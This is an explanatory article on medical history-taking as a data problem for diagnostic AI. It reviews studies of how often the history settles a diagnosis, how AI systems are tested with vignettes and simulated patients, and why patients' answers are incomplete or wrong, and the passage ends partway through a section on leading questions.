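# Clinical history-taking as a data problem for medical AI

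## What a medical history is and how AI systems come to need one

A medical history is the patient's account of symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and circumstances, which a clinician gathers by questioning. Doctors usually take the history first, then combine it with a physical examination and tests to work out what is wrong. AI systems that suggest diagnoses need the same information, which makes history-taking a data problem as well as a clinical skill. The information reaches a computer only after the patient has recalled it and put it into words, and someone has recorded those words, in whole or in part.

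### From "I feel dizzy" to a list of diagnoses

An essay in Sensible Medicine, an online publication by physicians, describes a 66-year-old woman, BW, who came to a clinic for an urgent visit after four days of dizziness. When the doctor pressed her, she said it came and went but was there more often than not. She could think of nothing that made it better or worse. The only other symptom she reported was feeling "bad and scared". The doctor repeatedly encouraged her to describe the dizziness, but she could say only that when she had it, she felt dizzy.

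The word "dizzy" matters because it covers several different things. Teachers tell trainees to ask "What do you mean, dizzy?" and then listen, since most patients will describe light-headedness, vertigo (a false sense of movement, often spinning), unsteadiness, or a vague feeling of being unwell. Spinning that starts when the patient rolls over in bed suggests a problem in the inner ear. Faintness on standing up, in someone who takes blood pressure tablets, suggests that the tablets are lowering their blood pressure too much. BW's physician thought that BW had trouble identifying the sensation as well as describing it. If so, there was no clearer account anywhere for the doctor to find.

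BW's one word is the presenting complaint, the problem the patient gives as the reason for the visit. The clinician then tries to fill in the history of the present illness. Washington State University's *Guide to the Medical History* lists what students should establish about each symptom: its timing, quantity, location, quality and setting, what aggravates or relieves it, and any accompanying symptoms. BW could supply little besides the timing. The rest of the history covers past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family illness, personal and social circumstances, and a "review of systems", which is a set of questions about each body system to find symptoms the patient has not thought to mention. The guide also has an entry for the source of the history and its reliability, which would be useful in BW's case.

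These parts overlap on purpose. StatPearls, an online reference for clinicians, gives the example of a patient who has had weight-loss surgery and probably has high cholesterol, but does not think of that as a disease. The patient won't mention it when asked about illnesses, but will mention the surgery when asked about operations, which tells the clinician that high cholesterol is likely. Social questions can matter just as much. Late Lyme disease can affect the heart, for example, and asking about recent hikes may reveal the cause. Clinicians don't ask everything at every visit. In an emergency, they keep to the immediate problem and leave the rest until the patient is stable.

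Clinicians start guessing at a diagnosis while they are still asking questions. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if the information does not yet explain the problem. The working diagnosis is often a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. Each answer moves some conditions up the list and others down. The clinician can stop before reaching certainty, once the remaining doubt is small enough for a sensible decision about treatment.

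Clinicians form diagnostic hypotheses early. In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, a 1988 study of 119 primary care encounters, the clinician's hypotheses included the right diagnosis after the presenting complaint alone in 78% of cases, and after the rest of the history in another 16%. Examination and quick laboratory tests seldom added the right diagnosis, but they helped to rule out wrong ones. The first sentence therefore matters a lot, and one like BW's gives the clinician little information. Careful questioning also takes time. *History Taking in Non-Acute Vestibular Symptoms* sets out a four-step method for dizziness and balance complaints, which takes a trained clinician at a specialist centre 10 to 15 minutes with a challenging patient.

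### How many diagnoses the history settles

Medical teachers often say that 80% of diagnoses come from the history alone. Zander (2022), in *A History of Patient History-Taking*, traced the evidence to a 1947 essay in *The Lancet* by Robert Platt. Platt recorded a diagnosis for 100 of his own patients after the history, again after the examination and again after any tests. The first diagnosis matched the last in 68 patients, and Platt judged it "substantially correct" in six more.

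Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) studied this systematically in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*. For four months, physicians at a weekly general medical clinic in Britain filled in a form for every new patient. They noted the diagnosis in the general practitioner's referral letter, then took the history and wrote down up to three possible diagnoses, dividing ten confidence points among these and "don't know". Then they examined the patient and scored again. Two months later, the team compared the forms with the diagnosis in the case records.

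The clinic saw 123 new patients. The team excluded three with incomplete forms and 40 whose general practitioners had already diagnosed high blood pressure, which left 80. In 66 of them (82.5%), the physician's diagnosis after reading the letter and taking the history was the one finally accepted. The examination was useful in seven patients, and tests in another seven. Eight patients had histories so unhelpful that the physician put nearly all the points on "don't know". Examination led to a diagnosis in two of those and laboratory tests in one, and the other five still had no clear physical cause for their symptoms two months later. Eight is a tiny group, but the result suggests that examination and tests do not reliably find the cause when the history is unhelpful.

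In 37 of the 80 patients, the final diagnosis was the one the general practitioner had given in the referral letter (this includes four patients for whom nobody ever found a diagnosis). The 82.5% figure therefore applies to specialists who take a history after reading another doctor's summary of it. The same clinic also made the final diagnosis, which a confident early opinion may have influenced. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying the figure beyond non-urgent patients whom general practitioners refer with specific complaints.

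In a 1992 replication in Salt Lake City, also with 80 medical outpatients, the history led to the final diagnosis slightly less often, in 61 patients (76%). The examination led to it in 10 and laboratory tests in nine. The internists' confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests, so the later steps often confirmed a diagnosis the doctor already had.

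The most recent replication of this kind, *Value of medical history in ophthalmology* (Wang, Asanad and colleagues, 2018), is also small. It used 115 consecutive new patients who came to a Los Angeles neuro-ophthalmology clinic in early 2009. Staff and trainees interviewed the patients behind closed doors. A senior specialist, who saw no referral notes, heard only each patient's age, gender, race and presenting complaint, then had to choose one diagnosis, which was right 56% of the time. The specialist then put follow-up questions to the staff and chose again, still without having met the patient, and was right 88% of the time. This is a cleaner test than Hampton's in one way, because the specialist had no referral letter and could not pick up clues from the patient's face or manner. But the specialist relied on trained interviewers to question the patients, the study tested only one specialist,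 who had decades of experience and was an author of the study, and the field depends on history more than most.

Other settings give lower figures. Zander reports that in Gerald Sandler's 1980 study of 630 patients, the history was decisive in 56%. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms in which the diagnosis was right after the history in only 41%. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, followed 442 patients admitted through an Israeli emergency department. According to a news report on that study in HealthExec's *AIM*, the history alone was key to the diagnosis in about 20% of cases, and the history together with the examination in roughly another 40%. Paley and colleagues counted which sources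 of information the doctors had found most helpful, which is a stricter test than whether the first guess turned out right, so their 20% is not quite comparable with Hampton's 82.5%. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from an Indian journal, found a higher figure of 77 of 98 (79%).

| Patients | Number | Settled by the history | Source |
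|---|---|---|---|
| Platt's own patients, 1947 | 100 | 74% | Zander |
| British general medical clinic, 1975 | 80 | 82.5%, with referral letter | Hampton and colleagues |
| Sandler's medical clinic, 1980 | 630 | 56% | Zander |
| Salt Lake City outpatients, 1992 | 80 | 76% | Zander |
| Indian study, 2000 | 98 | 79% | *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* |
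| Los Angeles neuro-ophthalmology clinic, 2009 | 115 | 88% | Wang and colleagues |
| Patients with chest symptoms | 243 | 41% | *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* |
| Israeli emergency admissions, 2011 | 442 | about 20% (history as the key element on its own) | Paley and colleagues |

Zander averages six of these studies, leaving out the chest patients and the emergency admissions, and gets 75.9%. That average gives Sandler's 630 patients no more weight than Hampton's 80. If every patient counts equally, the share falls to about 66%. "Most diagnoses, in non-urgent outpatients" is a fair reading, and 80% is towards the top of the range. Papers on diagnostic AI nonetheless quote 60–80% or "approximately 80%" as a reason to work on history-taking.

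### The systems, and what developers test them on

These AI systems are mostly large language models ("models" for short), which learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. The training text for a general-purpose model includes a lot of medicine. Developers can specialise the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model called AMIE for diagnostic conversation, using a mixture that included exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts of real consultations.

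Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers that lets them compare systems. MedQA, one of the datasets used to develop AMIE, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with 11,450 for training and 1,273 for testing. Many medical benchmarks rely on vignettes, written case summaries with the relevant facts already selected. Each vignette comes with a reference diagnosis, which researchers treat as correct when they score a system's accuracy.

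A vignette cannot answer questions, so researchers who want to test an interview need a person or a model to play the patient. Patient actors are people trained to play a patient from a script, and medical schools have long used them to examine students. Tu and colleagues had patient actors hold text-chat consultations with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors, across 149 scenarios. An AI-simulated patient, which is a language model instructed to answer as a patient would, is a cheaper alternative. For AMIE's training, the model playing the patient was instructed to answer the doctor's questions honestly and was given a complete vignette to answer from, whereas BW had no written case.

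### Three ways a history reaches a system

An AI system can get a patient's history from a clinical note (the clinician's written record of a visit), from a message the patient writes unprompted, or by interviewing the patient itself. The same model may perform very differently on the three, because only the note contains information that a clinician has already processed.

Whoever writes a note has chosen the questions, left out the answers that seemed irrelevant and put the rest into medical language. A note on BW might be just "four days of intermittent, non-specific dizziness, no triggers", and might well omit "bad and scared". *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, a 2026 study in general practice, gives some idea of how much clinicians leave out. The software gathered more items of patients' history than the general practitioners did, especially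 on allergies and family illness. The doctors thought many of the extra items unnecessary, such as an old cough, an undated ankle sprain and dizziness with no cause given. They found sifting through them so slow that they would not recommend the tool.

Selection helps the reader of a note only if the clinician selected well. In *The Human in the Room*, the emergency physician Jay Baruch (2025) describes asking ChatGPT about a woman who had come in late at night with chest pain and shortness of breath. The differential diagnosis was impressive but missed the real story, which was violence by someone she knew. Baruch had missed it too, so his description could hardly have included it.

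Vignettes have the same weakness in a milder form. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues (2024) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 30 vignettes, first with only the history and then with the examination and test findings added. It diagnosed 23 correctly from the history alone and 28 with all the information. The first score (76.6%) is close to the Salt Lake City doctors' 76%, but the doctors had to get the history from a patient, while ChatGPT received it as a finished paragraph. The researchers attributed several of the errors to facts the vignettes left out. The appendicitis case did not record whether the pain had moved, a classic sign, and the ear infection case did not mention the ear. Today's models are much stronger and would probably guess better, but they would still have to guess whether the pain had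 moved, which someone could ask the patient in a real consultation.

When patients send an unprompted message, they choose what to include. The *Sensible Medicine* essay describes VG, a successful professional with severe anxiety about health, who emails or phones the doctor whenever a new symptom appears. The symptom is always real, but VG exaggerates it, describing a sore knee as excruciating or a rash as being everywhere. VG's answers to simple follow-up questions are also unreliable until the two meet. Most people who type a question to a chatbot are not like VG, but they still write down what worries them and leave out what they do not know is relevant, like the patient who does not count high cholesterol as an illness.

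A system that interviews the patient can ask for the missing facts, but it has to know what to ask. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that more than 1,400 Japanese medical facilities use AI Monshin, which runs on a tablet in the waiting room. The patient enters age, sex and a free description of the problem. The software then asks about 20 questions, adjusting them to the answers so far, and the patient chooses each reply from a list. Finally, it converts the answers into medical terms and gives the doctor ten possible diagnoses. Fixed options produce tidy data, but a patient like BW might tick "spinning" just because it is on the list. AMIE instead chats in free text, so patients can use their own words, which the model must then interpret.

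Taking a history can consist mostly of interpreting the patient's words. One commenter on the *Sensible Medicine* essay recalled a patient who complained of "the whites". She did not know the word "diarrhea" or the proper names for the relevant parts of her body, and it took a long conversation in her own vocabulary to establish that she was passing mucus from the rectum. The cause was an uncommon rectal tumour. No reader, human or machine, would have understood a message from her, and a note written after five minutes might well have been wrong.

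Cases like hers suggest that history-taking may be the hardest data problem in medical AI, a claim that is plausible but unproven. A scan or a blood result exists as a file that another reader can go back to, whereas a history does not exist until someone asks for it, and a different question may get a different answer. Collecting more notes does not solve this, because notes hold only what some clinician thought to ask and bothered to write down. The claim depends on how much the history contributes to diagnosis, which is a lot in quiet outpatient clinics and a good deal less among patients with chest symptoms. It also depends on how hard medicine's other data problems are. It would be much weaker if models learned to interview ordinary patients well, or if records and test results could fill most of the gaps that patients leave.

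## Why patients' answers are incomplete or wrong

BW's doctor knew that something was missing, but often neither the doctor nor the patient notices. Suppose a middle-aged man sees a doctor about fatigue, and neither of them knows that he has acromegaly, a disorder in which the body makes too much growth hormone. He says that the fatigue started only recently, that he has no pain or weight loss, and that nothing else has changed. He thinks it may just be his age and knows plenty of people who are worse off, but his son insisted on the visit. The doctor finds nothing on examination and asks him to come back in a month. Acromegaly enlarges the hands, feet and face so slowly that people often have it for years before a doctor recognises it, and by then some of the changes are permanent.

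To answer a doctor's question, a patient has to understand it (comprehension), remember the relevant facts (recall), judge what they amount to (evaluation), and put the result into words he is willing to say (expression). He can make a mistake at any of these steps, and both he and the doctor may still leave satisfied. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from psychology experiments on students who weren't ill. These experiments can show that a kind of error exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in a clinic.

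### Comprehension

A patient who says "recently" may mean a year or two. A doctor who takes it to mean a few weeks will look for the wrong diseases, even though the patient hasn't forgotten or hidden anything. Everyday words cause such misunderstandings as well as technical ones. "Better" in "Do you feel better?" can mean improved or fully recovered, and the answer to "Do you drink much?" depends on what the patient thinks is a lot. Few patients ask which meaning the doctor intended, so they answer the question as they understood it.

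The wording of a question can also change the answer. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a traffic collision, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. Students who heard "smashed" gave higher speeds. They were also more likely to report broken glass (32% against 14%), though the film showed none. Patients may also hear criticism that the doctor didn't intend. An emergency doctor asks how long ago the chest pain began because the answer affects treatment, but a patient who waited all day may think the doctor is blaming them for the delay.

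Doctors also use more technical language than they realise. *General population's knowledge about the anatomical locations of organs and medical terms* (Harendza, Münter and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which trainee doctors used technical terms in 66% of their history-taking interactions. In another study it cites, trainees reported using plain language but used two jargon terms a minute with an actor playing a patient who had trouble understanding health information.

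Patients and doctors may disagree about where the organs are. Weinman, Yusuf and colleagues (2009), in *How accurate is patients' anatomical knowledge*, showed 722 people in London drawings of the body with an organ in four possible places and asked them to pick the right one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sample included 589 outpatients with heart, lung, kidney, liver or digestive disease or diabetes, and most of the others were users of a public library. Participants were right 52.5% of the time on the eight organs that a Glasgow study had tested in 1970, compared with 51.4% in that study.

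Having a disease in an organ did not always help patients locate it. Liver patients located the liver correctly more often than the public did (75% against 46%), and people with diabetes located the pancreas correctly more often (54% against 31%). But only half of the heart patients could locate the heart, a slightly smaller share than among the public.

Harendza and colleagues gave the 1970 questions to 537 people they approached on the streets of Hamburg in 2017. The Hamburg group did better than the Glasgow patients on four of the eight organs and on two of seven medical terms, "jaundice" and "diarrhoea". However, the two groups lived in different countries, and a high share of the Hamburg group had attended senior high school, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects progress since 1970. More recent studies in the UK and Hong Kong, cited in *The anatomical knowledge of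 Namibian school children*, again found that the public knew little basic anatomy.

Mistakes about anatomy matter whenever a patient names an organ as the site of a symptom. One patient in the focus groups for *Requirements for mHealth and Augmented Reality Apps for Patient Education* had always thought the stomach lay horizontally. When someone like that reports "stomach pain", the doctor needs to know where it hurts, and Weinman and colleagues note that patients can point. A patient typing to a chatbot cannot point unless the software offers a drawing.

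### Recall

The man with fatigue said that nothing else had changed. He might have remembered that his rings or shoes had become tight if the doctor had asked. Nobody can check a memory like that afterwards, but researchers can compare what people remember about their medicines with pharmacy records. The records are an imperfect standard, since some people buy tablets and never take them.

*The relationship between self-reported and registry-based data on use of psychoactive medications* (Rauma, Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues, 2013) compared a 1999 postal survey of 11,031 Finnish women, aged 57 to 68, with the national prescription register. The survey asked the women to write down the names of the prescribed medicines they were taking. Of those who had bought diuretics (drugs that increase urine output, often for high blood pressure) in the previous four months, 83% listed them, compared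 with 55% of those who had bought antidepressants. Among women not on antidepressants, 29% of those who had bought other psychoactive drugs, such as sleeping pills, listed them.

Embarrassment cannot fully explain why some women did not list their psychoactive drugs. Women who took these drugs were also less likely than other women to list their diuretics (76% against 85%), and few people are ashamed of taking a diuretic. Among antidepressant users, 70% of the heaviest third listed the drugs, against 35% of the lightest third, so many of the missing reports may have come from women who took the tablets only occasionally and did not think of themselves as being on medication. False reports were rare. Sixty-six women listed an antidepressant that they had not bought in the previous four months, and all but 12 of them had bought one within the year.

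Self-reports were much more complete in a Scottish study. Hafferty, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Self-reported medication use validated through record linkage to national prescribing data*, compared six months of dispensing records with the answers of 10,244 adults who had ticked "yes" or "no" beside several types of medicine. People reported 97% of cholesterol-lowering treatment, 86% of blood pressure treatment and 85% of antidepressant treatment. The Scottish volunteers were younger on average than the Finnish women, but the form of the question probably explains part of the difference, because the volunteers only had to recognise a type of medicine, whereas the Finnish women had to recall a name.

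The Scottish figure for mood stabilisers was 40%, which may reflect the drugs' range of uses rather than stigma. Several of them also treat epilepsy, and a patient who takes one for seizures could honestly tick "no". Hafferty and colleagues list this range of uses among the likely reasons for disagreement, and their antidepressant figure fell from 85% to 75% when they counted amitriptyline, which doctors also prescribe for pain. A patient can therefore remember every tablet and still answer wrongly because they don't classify their drugs the way the question does.

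Many patients do not know what their medicines are for. Bülow, Clausen and colleagues (2024), in *Patients' knowledge of the indications for their medications*, reviewed 99 studies. Fourteen of these measured the share of patients who knew the purpose of every medicine they took, which ranged from 19% among long-term psychiatric inpatients to 87% in general practice, with a median of 59%. The studies are hard to compare because only 27 of the 99 reported the question they asked, and they worded it in 25 different ways.

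Patients remember what a medicine is for more easily than its name. In *Determinants of exit-knowledge of ambulatory patients on their dispensed medications*, 80% of 400 people leaving a hospital pharmacy in Ethiopia knew why they were taking their medicine, but only 32% could name it. In *Communication and patient participation influencing patient recall of treatment discussions*, patients could name fewer than half of the medicines they had just discussed with their clinicians.

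Patients with more complicated histories tend to report them less consistently. *Information on actual medication use and drug-related problems in older patients* compared the medicine lists that older patients gave in a questionnaire and again in an interview. The two lists agreed on 91% of medicines for patients taking fewer than ten, and on 78% for those taking ten or more. Agreement was also lower for patients with low health literacy (difficulty understanding and using health information) than for others, at 83.5% against 88.6%, though the margins of error overlap. Long-term treatment can make patients' reports more reliable. In *Agreement Between Self‐Reported Antirheumatic Medications and Pharmaceutical Claims*, a study of Australians with inflammatory arthritis, patients' reports matched dispensing claims closely for most of the newer specialist drugs and less well for prescription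 opioids.

Symptoms and past events have no such register, and people misdate them as well as forget them. They commonly place an event closer to the present than it was, which is called telescoping. Six months after the eruption of Mount St. Helens, Loftus and Wesley Marburger asked Seattle residents about attempted robberies. Of those asked about "the last 6 months", 9.2% reported one, compared with 1.5% of those asked about the time since the eruption. Almost all the events reported by the first group turned out to have happened more than six months earlier. In a clinic, telescoping makes a slow illness look sudden, and it can lead a patient to refuse a tetanus booster because an injection 14 years ago feels like one from the past decade. Asking whether the fatigue was already there on the patient's last birthday works better than asking whether it began within a given number of months.

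People also merge similar episodes into one typical memory. Someone who had six headaches in a year may describe a composite of them and leave out the one that differed, which might have been the most important. And people remember things that never happened. In another of Loftus's experiments, participants read four short stories about their own childhoods, one of them invented, and wrote down what they recalled of each. They remembered 68% of the real events and 29% of the invented ones. Similarly, a patient who has decided that an illness began with food poisoning may come to remember a suspicious meal.

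Prompts can help people remember, but they can also make recall worse. In one experiment, students memorised 30 words. Half were then shown 29 of the words and asked for the missing one, and only 20% could supply it. Among the students who had to recall the whole list unaided, 55% came up with that same word. Yet students who struggled to think of three white foods had little trouble with three white dairy foods. This is probably because "dairy" narrows the search, while the 29 words crowd out the missing one. Asking a patient about tight rings also narrows the search, whereas a long checklist of symptoms, on paper or on a tablet, may have the opposite effect.

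### Evaluation

The man has noticed his tiredness and remembers it, but he compares himself with friends who are in a worse state and has decided that it is normal for his age. People judge their health against what they expect and against other people, so the same tiredness can seem like a problem to one person and not to another. Such comparisons can have a strong effect. When researchers rated the expressions of Olympic medallists, bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists, probably because the bronze medallists could easily imagine winning nothing.

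Beliefs about causes also change what people feel. In one experiment, researchers gave students a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would cause sweating, irregular breathing and anxiety. These students tolerated 26 shocks on average, compared with 16 for students who took nothing, presumably because they blamed the pill for the effects of the shocks. A patient who is sure that a new tablet is causing their palpitations may likewise report them as a side effect and never mention that the palpitations began before the first dose.

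Patients sometimes have to classify a sensation, and the best data on how badly they can do this come from dizziness. *Taking the History From a Dizzy Patient* (2007), by Newman-Toker, Guardabascio and colleagues, explains that traditional teaching ties each type of dizziness to a cause: vertigo to the balance organs, near-fainting to the heart and circulation, unsteadiness to the nervous system, and anything vaguer to a psychiatric or metabolic problem. The scheme works only if patients can tell the types apart.

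*Imprecision in patient reports of dizziness symptom quality* (2007) draws on interviews with patients at two urban emergency departments in the summer of 2005. Of 1,342 people screened, 872 had felt dizzy, light-headed or off-balance in the past week or had been bothered by it before. The interviewers asked about the sensation in four ways: an open question, a list from which patients could choose several types, a list from which they chose the best one, and a direct question about spinning or motion.

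The patients' answers were inconsistent. When they could choose several types of dizziness from a list, 62% chose more than one, and 54% left out a type they had mentioned in their own description minutes before. Of the 218 patients who had not mentioned vertigo, spinning or motion in answer to the other questions, 70% said "yes" to the direct question. When the interviewers asked again for the single best description about six minutes later, 52% gave a different answer, although this description is supposed to guide the diagnosis. Dizziness was at least part of the reason for coming in for only 44% of these patients, so the others may have given it less thought.

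The same patients gave clear and consistent answers about how long the dizziness lasted and what set it off. Those answers could still be wrong, since someone can repeat the same mistake, but when a patient's answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. In *TiTrATE*, Newman-Toker and Edlow (2015) call diagnosis by type of dizziness flawed and propose starting with timing and triggers, then choosing an examination to fit. By that standard, BW's doctor spent much of the interview on the question that dizzy patients answer least reliably, though BW had already given a usable account of the timing.

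Many doctors would say that anxiety also distorts a history. The physician who treats VG, the anxious patient in the Sensible Medicine essay, thinks anxiety clouds how VG experiences a symptom. That is one doctor's impression of patients he knows well, and the measured evidence is indirect. Mood does change how people rate themselves. In one experiment, people interviewed in a pleasant office rated their health at 9.4 on an 11-point scale, while those interviewed in a hot, smelly laboratory with a flickering light rated theirs at 8.1. A crowded emergency department could plausibly have a similar effect, making patients seem sicker on arrival and better once they have a quiet room, regardless of treatment.

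Distress does not seem to make every kind of answer less accurate, though. Hafferty and colleagues measured psychological distress in their Scottish volunteers and found no significant link with failing to report a medicine. If anything, the more distressed people were slightly better at reporting antidepressants. So anxiety may well affect how bad a symptom seems but have little effect on how patients report simple facts, such as whether they take a particular tablet. These results don't measure how much anxiety inflates symptom reports, so a clinician or program that discounts an anxious patient's account by a fixed amount would be guessing.

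### Expression

A patient can understand the question, remember the facts and judge them correctly, and still not tell the doctor. Sometimes illness prevents the patient from explaining. The physician in the Sensible Medicine essay treats a muddled history as a clinical finding, because dementia, delirium and psychiatric disease can all cause one. Dozens of his "poor historians" became fluent once he treated the underlying problem, such as alcohol withdrawal.

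Some patients invent or exaggerate symptoms to get something they need. Several of one clinician's patients told the nurse they had chest pain, then admitted they had said so only to get an appointment. Others exaggerate a sinus infection to get an antibiotic, often because they fear the doctor will dismiss a milder complaint.

Patients probably withhold information more often than they invent it. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, ran two online surveys of American adults in 2015. One recruited 2,011 people, with an average age of 36, through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The other recruited 2,499 people aged 50 or over through a survey company. In the younger sample, 81.1% said they had ever avoided telling a health care provider at least one of seven things listed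 in the survey, compared with 61.4% in the older sample.

| Ever avoided telling a provider that they... | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the provider's recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| Did not understand the instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Did not take a prescription as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
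| Took a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The headline figures overstate the problem for diagnosis. None of the seven items is a symptom, and the two most common, disagreeing with the doctor's advice and not understanding it, are reactions that a patient could hide while still giving a perfect history. The surveys also asked whether patients had ever withheld information, so one omission in a lifetime counts as much as a habit. This inflates the totals, as Elstein argued in a commentary on the surveys, reported in AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show*. But people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from a survey, so Levy and colleagues think their figures are more likely too low than too high.

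When asked why they had withheld information, respondents mostly gave reasons to do with how the doctor would react. In the younger sample, they cited not wanting to be lectured or judged in 82% of cases, not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour was in 76%, and embarrassment in 61%. The figures for the older sample were 64%, 61% and 50%. Not wanting to take up the doctor's time was one reason for nearly half of the younger sample's omissions and over a third of the older sample's. In about a third of cases in both groups, one reason was that the respondent hadn't thought the information mattered, which is closer to a mistake about relevance than to concealment. Respondents could pick several reasons, and they may have settled on some of them afterwards.

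Women, younger people and people in worse health were more likely to have withheld information. The link with poor health is a problem because these patients' histories matter most. Patients also leave things out when clinicians don't ask. Levy and colleagues cite a review in which 20% to 77% of cancer patients, depending on the study, had not told their clinicians about complementary treatments, and one of the most common reasons was that they had not been asked.

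Patients also withhold more serious information. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (2019), Levy, Scherer and colleagues reported on a survey of 4,510 American adults about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. For each of these, at least a quarter of those who had experienced it had not told their clinician. Embarrassment, fear of judgement and fear of what might follow were again among the main reasons. The woman whose chest pain Baruch put to ChatGPT, and who turned out to be a victim of violence, is the kind of patient this study concerns. Elstein suggested letting patients disclose such things through an impersonal questionnaire, and there is some evidence that people tell machines more.

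### What a wrong answer does to a diagnosis

A doctor or program that takes every answer at face value will be too confident. We can calculate by how much using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is in people with a disease than in people without it. If 80% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, and 10% of people without the disease have it, the symptom's likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 10% = 8.

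The doctor can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of disease with this likelihood ratio. The rule works on odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 10% of patients like this one have the disease, the odds before asking are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. After a truthful "yes", the doctor multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of 8 to get 8 to 9. The probability of disease has therefore risen from 10% to 8 ÷ (8 + 9), or 47%.

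That calculation uses the symptom itself, but the doctor has only the patient's report of it. Suppose that 70% of people who have the symptom report it, and 10% of people who do not have it report it anyway. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 900 do not:

| | With the disease (100) | Without the disease (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the symptom | 80 | 90 |
| Have the symptom and say "yes" | 56 | 63 |
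| Lack the symptom but say "yes" | 2 | 81 |
| All who say "yes" | 58 | 144 |

58% of people with the disease say "yes", against 16% of people without it, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 58% ÷ 16% = 3.6. The odds of disease after a "yes" are 3.6 to 9, a probability of 29%. The table gives the same result, since 58 of the 202 people who say "yes" have the disease. A doctor who treats the "yes" as proof of the symptom believes the chance of disease is nearly 50%, when it is 29%.

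Forgetting a symptom and falsely reporting one affect the likelihood ratio differently. If the only error were that 30% of people with the symptom failed to mention it, 56 people with the disease and 63 without it would say "yes". The likelihood ratio would still be 8, because forgetting reduces both groups by the same proportion. If the only error were the false reports, the ratio would drop to 4.3 and a "yes" would mean a 32% chance of disease. Most of the loss in the example therefore comes from the 81 people who say "yes" but have neither the disease nor the symptom. They outnumber everyone else without the disease who says "yes", because so many people could make that mistake.

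Forgetting weakens a "no" more than false reports do. If every answer were true, a "no" would lower the chance of disease from 10% to 2.4%. With forgetting alone, it lowers the chance only to 5.0%, and with false reports as well, only to 5.3%.

The example's 70% reporting rate is about right for medicines. Rauma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients with high blood pressure correctly recalled about 70% of their current medicines. The 10% false-report rate is far too high, because fewer than 1% of the Finnish women without a recent antidepressant purchase claimed to be taking one. With the antidepressant figures (55% reported, 1% reported falsely), the example gives a likelihood ratio of 6.9 for a "yes", close to the ideal 8, but a "no" still leaves a 6.2% chance of disease. Patients are probably taking the medicines they name, but they may be taking several even if they name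 none.

The true rates of symptoms are mostly unknown, because no register records whether a patient felt the room spinning. The dizziness study found that 70% of patients who had not mentioned spinning reported it when asked directly. Either the earlier questions missed a real symptom, or the direct question prompted a false "yes". These explanations change the likelihood ratio in opposite directions, and which one is right cannot be determined from the interviews alone.

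The example also assumes that sick and healthy people misreport at the same rates, which may not be true. If worry led 20% of people with neither the disease nor the symptom to report the symptom, with everything else unchanged, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.3 and a "yes" would mean about a 20% chance of disease. But people with the disease might have a worse form of the symptom and report it more reliably, which would raise the ratio.

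Asking twice helps if the errors are independent, meaning that a wrong first answer doesn't make a wrong second answer more likely. Two "yes" answers would then raise the probability to 43%, close to the 47% the doctor could justify by knowing for certain that the patient had the symptom. But the man who attributes his fatigue to age will probably do so every time. It is also a mistake to multiply by 3.6 twice, as if the two answers were separate findings, because that gives 59%, which is higher than even certainty about the symptom would justify.

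## How the interview and the written note change the account

Another drawback of asking a patient the same thing twice is that the first question can change the second answer. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a pram. Some then answered questions that assumed things the film did not contain, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Others answered plain versions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and the rest answered neither. A week later, everyone answered the plain questions. On average, 29.2% of the students who had read the false assumptions said "yes" to things that were not in the film, compared with 15.6% of those who had read the plain questions and 8.4% of those who had read neither.

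A doctor's question could have the same effect. If a woman says only that she feels dizzy and her doctor asks when the spinning started, she may tell the next doctor that the room spins. The two doctors would then seem to have found vertigo independently. The effect may well be smaller in a clinic, because patients live with their symptoms, whereas the students saw a brief film once.

### Open, closed and leading questions

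An open question, such as "What brings you in today?", lets the patient choose what to say. A closed question, such as "Is it worse at night?", limits the answer to yes, no or a choice from a short list. A leading question suggests its own answer, and the person asking may not notice. In an unpublished study that Loftus describes, 40 people thought they were taking part in market research on headache remedies. Those asked whether they got headaches "frequently, and, if so, how often" reported an average of 2.2 a week. Those asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently" reported an average of 0.7.

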